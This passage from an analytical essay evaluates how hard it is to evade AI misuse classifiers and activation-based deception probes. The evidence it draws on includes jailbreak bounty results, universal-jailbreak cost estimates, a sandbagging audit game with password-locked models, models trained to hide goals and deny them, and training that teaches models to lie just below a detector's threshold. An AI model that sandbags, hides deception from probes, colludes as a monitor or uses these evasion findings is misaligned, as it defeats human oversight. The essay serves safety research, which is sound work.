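Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious evasion, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues consider this system the most robust of the four, but one evasion is too few to rank it with confidence. If its true rate of serious evasions were the same as that of the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 queries would produce at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the older design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Experts outside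 the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The table is also a rough check on the idea that flagging less makes a detector easier to evade. The older design refused the most traffic, yet testers found the most evasions per query in it. The systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that flagging less is harmless, but if it did make evasion easier, the effect was too small to outweigh the improvements in design.

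### Google's probes for Gemini

The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* check only the prompt for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions.

Google DeepMind's researchers trained their probes on short prompts, although Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. An existing design, the attention probe, takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short request can count for very little in a long one. The design that the researchers selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They compared both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that they simply instructed to classify prompts. The shares of harmful prompts that each one missed were:

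| Harmful prompts | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguises written by a model | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On very long prompts, a better way of combining the token scores removed nearly all of the misses. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the computing resources. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, whereas the original attention probe flagged none. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of these harmless prompts.

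This failure had little to do with small distances between prompts, because a million-token prompt is hundreds of thousands of insertions away from the short request it contains. That is far more than any certificate or theorem discussed so far covers.

For the new disguises, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a prompt around each attack. An automated grader checked that Gemini's answers were still harmful, so the prompts that got through belong to the missed set. But each prompt was a new text, possibly very different from the original request, so these prompts support claim (b) only if the word "nearby" is removed.

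Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Flash on every prompt. If Flash is run only on the 8% of prompts about which the probe is least certain, the pair has a lower error than either alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the error bars are wide. This measure of error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss. On ordinary short prompts, the selected probe's false positive rate was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% for Flash.

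Google has since drawn on these results to deploy misuse probes in Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic is more optimistic, arguing that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. Google's test offers little support for that, since the new disguises got past the selected probe about twice as often as they got past Flash. However, Anthropic's probe also reads the answer, which may make it harder to evade.

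### Commercial supervisors and general-purpose models

A company without its own classifiers can buy or download a supervision system. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five of these systems with six general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They simply asked the general-purpose models whether each prompt was harmful. The test used 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones.

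The general models scored between 0.825 and 0.926 on a combined measure with a maximum of 1, and the specialised systems scored between 0.646 and 0.820. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, used a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The "bitter lesson" is an older observation in AI research that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

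The differences were largest for plain requests. All six general models caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 63%, and two other specialised systems caught none, so an adversary could evade those two without changing the request. Geometry cannot explain these differences, because a theorem that covers every detector also covers GPT-4, one of the general models that caught every request.

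General-purpose models often answered requests that they themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. A separate check by the same model would therefore catch many requests that the model answers despite its safety training.

Specialised classifiers have since partly caught up with general models. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On plain requests, the specialised classifier Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and the best general model caught 93.5%, a difference that was not significant. Specialised classifiers were typically about five times faster than general models.

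General models still caught more disguised harmful requests than specialised detectors on three of four datasets, and they raised fewer false alarms. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in suspicious-looking disguises, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many specialised detectors react to the disguise rather than to the harm. Such a detector's flagged set overlaps poorly with the behaviour set, however deep its members are.

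Qwen3Guard did not flag any of the 300 harmless plain prompts, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, twenty times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's system refuses. A test of this size is too small to show whether a detector is usable when misuse is rare. Neither comparison included the in-house classifiers of companies such as Anthropic.

### Expert hours and dollars

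According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than 7 hours to find one in another released six months later. The institute attributes such progress to additional layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers.

This is a real improvement, but the factor of 40 compares different kinds of work. The experts exploited a weakness that was already public in the first system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Each figure also describes a single search, and the institute does not name the developers, so the two systems may not be successive models from one company.

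Progress is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that jailbreaking took about 5 hours of work for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute found that the strength of safeguards depended mainly on how much effort a company had put into them.

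Determined testers and automated search have both defeated deployed classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that these included the classifiers on the best-defended systems.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of evasion in dollars. Its researchers ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field they tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

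FAR.AI acknowledges that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find, and that a skilled attacker could do better. The figures also cover the whole system, including the model's own training to refuse, so the results may not be due to the classifiers alone.

Claim (c) is therefore true of every system the UK institute had tested by the end of 2025, if the adversary is an expert with hours to work. If the adversary has a few hundred dollars and FAR.AI's tools, the claim is true of two of the four models and apparently false of the other two. The cost of evasion varies more than a hundredfold between systems that do much the same job, so it depends heavily on how companies build them.

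### Why hours do not measure edits

An input that the classifier misses can be very close to a flagged prompt and still be hard to find, for example when misses are scattered at random. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 13 million neighbours that differ from it by one token. If all 198,000 queries in Anthropic's last test had been used on the neighbours of a single prompt, they would have covered only 1.5% of them. So the failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't show that flagged prompts are far from the nearest miss.

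An evasion can also be easy to find but far from the original request. If someone replaces every word of a request and the detector misses the new version on the first attempt, the search took almost no effort, but the edit distance is as large as the whole prompt. Successful evasions often change most of a prompt or surround it with much more text than it contained. They show that the detector does not cover the whole behaviour set, but not that the original request was near the edge of the flagged set.

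A universal jailbreak is a method for turning many different questions into prompts that get past the classifier, so no single edit distance describes it. Finding one is harder than finding a single prompt the classifier misses, and a classifier with no universal jailbreak can still miss many individual prompts.

An adversary who gets past the classifier may also get worse help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, using two strategies of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers. The model normally answered 74% of the questions correctly, but only 32% with one strategy and 49% with the other. A yes-or-no measure of whether an attack succeeded would not show this drop.

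### Reading answers, limiting tries and banning accounts

An adversary writes all of the input to a detector that reads only prompts, but only part of the input to one that also reads the model's answer. Suppose a 100-token prompt produces a 2,400-token answer. Dai and Gifford's theorem still applies to strings of 2,500 tokens, and most flagged strings are within 77 substitutions of an unflagged one. But some of those substitutions may fall in the answer, which the adversary cannot edit directly. They need a prompt that leads the model to write an unflagged answer that still contains the help they want.

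If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, we can also treat the model and the classifier together as one rule about prompts. The theorem covers this rule too, provided the rule flags no more than half of all prompts. Reading answers can make the detector better and the search harder, but the theorem still applies.

Limits on tries and account bans make evasions harder to find, but they don't change how far an evading prompt is from the prompts that get flagged. The testers of Anthropic's final system made 198,000 queries and found one serious evasion. If half of those queries had raised a flag, and Anthropic had closed every account after ten flags, the same search would have taken about 9,900 accounts.

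Bans are less effective if the adversary can practise on a similar system elsewhere or copy a published method, as the institute's experts did in the case that took them only 10 minutes. The company can then retrain the classifier, which changes the boundary of what it flags. Anthropic's demo did not include this kind of response.

Even imperfect protection can stop a project that needs many answers. In what they call an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues assumed, from their best tester's results, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step project. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Like Greenblatt's plan for human review, this model fails if the attacker has one reliable method, which is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

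### How to measure depth

A test of the geometric claim would start with harmful messages that people have actually written and that the detector flags. With full access to the detector, the developer would search for the fewest token changes that remove the flag from each message. People would then check whether the changed message still asks for the same help. If it doesn't, the search would continue for the nearest unflagged version that does. The number of changes needed to remove the flag bears on claim (a), and the number needed to remove it while preserving the request bears on claim (b).

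A search gives only an upper limit on each distance, because a smaller change may also escape the flag. Certificates could give lower limits for some messages. Testing random changes of the same size would show what share of them escape the flag, and so how likely an adversary without access would be to succeed by chance. None of the evaluations of deployed classifiers described here reports these numbers.

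To test whether rarity itself makes the detector easy to evade, the developer could repeat the measurement at several thresholds. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more messages, so a message's depth can only stay the same or increase. If depth increased sharply, rarity would matter a great deal. If one or two changes were still enough to evade the detector at a low threshold, the more likely cause would be that it relies on a few words.

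A developer could also measure how the depth of real messages grows with their length. If these messages behaved like the strings in Dai and Gifford's theorem, their depth would grow no faster than the square root of their length with any detector. If depth grew in proportion to length with at least one detector, this limit would not apply to the messages people send.

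## Deception probes that read a model's activations

For a linear probe, we can calculate depth, the distance from a flagged activation to the nearest unflagged one, directly from the activation's score. But this distance is between activations, and we can't convert it into a number of edits to a text.

### Building a probe and setting its threshold

To train a deception probe, researchers need activations from honest and dishonest speech that are alike in every other way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers write a factual statement into the conversation as the model's reply. They pair this reply with two system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), instructing the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. Because the reply is the same both times, the probe has to learn from how the instruction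 changed the model's activations.

They also leave out the last few tokens of the reply, because otherwise the probe could just learn to recognise false statements. For a sentence about the blue whale, they might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the model writes "largest" or "smallest".

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each number in the activation. The probe's score for an activation a is

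s = w·a + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In use, the detector usually averages the score over the tokens of a reply. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the developer scores many harmless replies and sets the threshold t at the level that 1% of them exceed. The flagged set is a half-space, and a flagged activation has depth (s − t)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

### How deep flagged activations are

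Suppose a probe's scores on ordinary activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the ordinary activations that the probe flags exceed it by only 0.34 standard deviations on average. With the threshold at 4 standard deviations, the probe flags about one ordinary activation in 32,000, and these exceed the threshold by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, so the rarer flagged set is thinner, as with strings.

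A more complicated detector would not help, because of the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If a set contains a share Φ(a) of a Gaussian distribution, then the points within a distance r of it make up at least Φ(a + r). Half-spaces reach this minimum.

In our case the unflagged set contains 0.99 = Φ(2.33) of all activations, so at least Φ(2.33 + r) of them lie within r of it. At most 1 − Φ(2.33 + r) of activations can therefore be flagged at a depth greater than r, and a linear probe reaches this limit exactly. If activations are Gaussian in every direction, no detector that flags 1% of them, even a large neural network, can have an average depth above 0.34.

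But nearly all of these flagged activations are false alarms. The activations we care about come from a model that is deceiving someone, and they may have a quite different distribution. Suppose their scores are also Gaussian with the same spread, but centred higher:

| | Threshold 2.33 (1% false positives) | Threshold 4.26 (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: average depth when flagged | 0.34 | 0.21 |
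| Deceptive, centred at 4.08: share caught | 96% | 43% |
| Deceptive, centred at 4.08: average depth when caught | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Deceptive, centred at 6: share caught | 99.99% | 96% |
| Deceptive, centred at 6: average depth when caught | 3.67 | 1.83 |

The inequality does not limit these deeper values, because it weights each activation by how often it occurs in ordinary use. As with watermarked text, the inputs that matter can be much deeper than the average flagged input. A stricter threshold makes the caught activations shallower only because the threshold moves closer to them.

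### Activation distance is not edit distance

A small edit to a text can move the model's activations a long way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained probes on prompts instructing the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character. The two prompts differ by one word, and a probe works only if that word moves the activations across its boundary. A flagged activation can therefore be several standard deviations past the boundary even when changing one word of the text would leave it unflagged. This supports only claim (a), that an unflagged input is nearby, because changing the word also changes the instruction from dishonesty to honesty. Conversely, a complete paraphrase may hardly change the score.

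Most possible activations also cannot be produced by any text. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁷⁹⁴ texts of up to 2,500 tokens. An activation of 8,000 16-bit numbers can take about 10³⁸⁵³² values. Even if every text produced a different activation, these texts could reach only a tiny fraction of those values. The nearest unflagged activation may therefore be impossible for a user to produce by typing.

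*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a related result about *steering*, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations using access to its internals. Steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce exactly. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but experiments on a model with coarsely rounded numbers gave consistent results. The paper leaves open whether some prompt can come very close to the steered activation, which matters more for evasion. If texts can produce many unflagged activations just beyond the probe's boundary, it makes little difference that they cannot produce the nearest one.

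### Apollo Research's probe

The best-known test of a linear deception probe is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that they trained the probe on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested it in situations where a model deceived spontaneously. In one of these, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. Another test set involved roleplaying.

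The probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%, according to the summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025).

A UK AI Security Institute replication in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The method averages the score over each reply and sets the threshold at the level that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all replies and set the threshold at the level that 1% of tokens exceed, which gives long replies more weight. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive answers caught on the roleplaying set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

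The probe and its scores were the same in both cases. If the scores for deceptive answers are roughly Gaussian, the correction moved the threshold by only 1.1 standard deviations of those scores. Cooney and colleagues add that Apollo's own team had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that choices such as which layer to read could considerably change the share of deceptive answers caught.

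### Deciding which examples are deceptive

To measure how often a probe misses deception, we need examples that we know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough of them. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

A model may instead say false things out of habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum playing dead, which deceives predators without planning to change what they believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to change what Alice believes either.

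Roleplay is another difficulty. The insider-trading test's instructions give the model an elaborate character to play, so it may be writing fiction rather than deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues showed prompts from a popular honesty test to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked who had probably written them, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believes the prompt, then "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie, and a good probe should not flag it.

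They considered several workarounds for these problems, such as detecting any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They think these are valuable but not sufficient.

Without reliable labels, we don't know which inputs belong to the behaviour set, so we can't say how far a caught input is from a missed one. Smith and colleagues also question whether deception has any common internal sign. For example, a program that looked up every reply in an enormous table could give deceptive answers, but nothing in its internal workings would distinguish them from honest ones. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work like this, but a probe can generalise only if different deceptions leave similar traces in the activations, and whether they do is an empirical question.

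### Failures without an adversary

Much of the evidence against deception probes comes from cases where nobody is trying to evade them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail on types of lies they were not trained on, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. *AgentDecept* accordingly defines separate probe targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

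Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour. A probe built to Apollo's design had a median *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classified correctly) of 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained lies. Guessing would give 0.5. If the false positive rate was still 1%, the probe caught about 5% of the trained lies.

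The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest responses. But if the scores for both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about 9% of lies at a 1% false positive rate.

Probes might also fail when a developer updates the model they read. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for toxic comments. These classifiers are logistic regressions on embeddings, much as a deception probe is a logistic regression on activations. When they added random noise to the embeddings to simulate an update, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and 72% of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%. A developer who monitored only the classifier's confidence might not notice the failure.

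The change is much larger by the paper's own formula than the shift of about 1 degree it reports. Each embedding has 896 coordinates, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each coordinate has a total length of about 0.6. Adding that noise to an embedding of length 1 turns it by roughly 31 degrees.

Their explanation also accounts for only part of the collapse. They suggest that the noise in the score became about as large as the signal. If the noise doubled the variance of Gaussian scores, the AUROC would fall from 0.85 to about 0.77, not to 0.50. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently from random noise.

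Still, they sensibly advise retraining the classifier and testing it on labelled data whenever the model changes. Retraining a linear probe takes little compute, so this kind of failure is easier to fix than a deliberate evasion.

### Larger training sets and more complex probes

If probes fail on new kinds of lies because their training was narrow, broader training should help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compiled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half contain a knowing falsehood, defined as a statement the model believes to be false. This definition is one of the workarounds Smith and colleagues considered. In the training data, something earlier in the conversation usually contradicts the statement, so the label doesn't depend on guessing the model's beliefs.

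They also built probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. They tested these probes on AI agents that were given a normal task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a second task the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

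On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With the model Qwen3.5-397B and a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe's detection rate for steps from the start of the secret task onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data tested.

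These results are limited because the text monitors could not see the agent's written reasoning, and providers blocked many of the requests to several leading commercial models, which made those models do badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself, whereas a deployed probe needs a threshold that holds on new traffic. They found that false positives may be a problem in deployment, and on long tasks they had to ask a more specific question to avoid them.

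The probes did well even when the text contained no evidence of lying. In one test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it gave the same denial of having that goal, and a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. No text classifier could do this from the denials alone. For five of eight models trained to have hidden goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues' study, where the older probes did much worse, so those failures were not caused by an inherent limit of reading activations.

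The probes did not work in every case. The AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, although it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Another model secretly promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to free users. At the same 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who tested only the free service would have found nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users.

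### A game designed to mislead the auditors

A test is harder when someone has designed it to mislead the tester. Taylor and colleagues ran a game of this kind to test whether *sandbagging*, where a model hides what it can do, could be detected. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed unless the input contained a password. A blue team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbagging models.

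In that first phase, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that they would deploy only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. They had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts.

The blue team's probes, which followed Apollo's approach, had correctly flagged Cedar. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the blue team, with good reason, did not trust the probes enough to act on them. The red team had taught some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that triggered false alarms. Another innocent model's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations.

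The probes failed on Oak, the other sandbagger, whose probe scores were no higher when it was underperforming. It is unclear whether this counts as missed deception, because the red team had trained Oak directly to underperform, so its behaviour may have been a habit rather than deliberate deception.

The rules did not allow the red team to train a model against the probes, so the game tested whether probes withstand deliberate attempts to confuse them, but not optimisation against them. It included only five models and one blue team, too few to estimate an error rate.

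### When the model is the adversary

A user who wants to evade a probe can choose only the text. If the model itself is the adversary, or if its training rewards undetected deception, the probe reads activations that the adversary computes. Training can change the activations that a given text produces, so the same text may score far above the probe's threshold before training and below it afterwards.

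Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They gave a model 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 point for a true answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a share p of lies regardless of their wording, a lie earns 2 − 3p points on average, which is less than a true answer earns when p is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would be caught should therefore become honest even with a mediocre detector.

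When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models that could explore during training learned to tell lies it missed, and ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers. Many of these lies scored well above truthful answers but just below the detector's threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

The same training method produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when there was a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. A method that learned from a fixed set of answers, without exploring, kept the rate of lying below 25% with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

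This is strong evidence for claim (c) when the searcher is a training process and the detector misses many lies. The detector read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so a trained model could evade it only by writing different text. The result therefore does not show that the models hid anything in their activations.

It is less clear how easily a model can hide deception in its own activations. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate optimisation defeated such probes. But ordinary training doesn't aim to defeat them, and FAR.AI's deception team argue in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that hiding from a probe should then be harder than hiding from a monitor that reads text. They think a model needs its internal representations to do its work, so suppressing them would make it less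 capable. Typical training also puts more pressure on a model's outputs than on its activations.

A linear probe also cannot collude with the model it monitors, because it only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. A language model used as a monitor can. The same team built one that was accurate on nearly all inputs but always approved transcripts in which it had itself helped with biological weapons.

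Their argument depends on whether the model needs the particular direction that the probe reads. A probe measures one direction among thousands, so a model might be able to represent the information it needs for deception in a different way. A direct test would train models to deceive while evading a probe on their own activations, then measure how much capability they lose. Cooney and colleagues consider training against detectors an important next step but did not attempt it.
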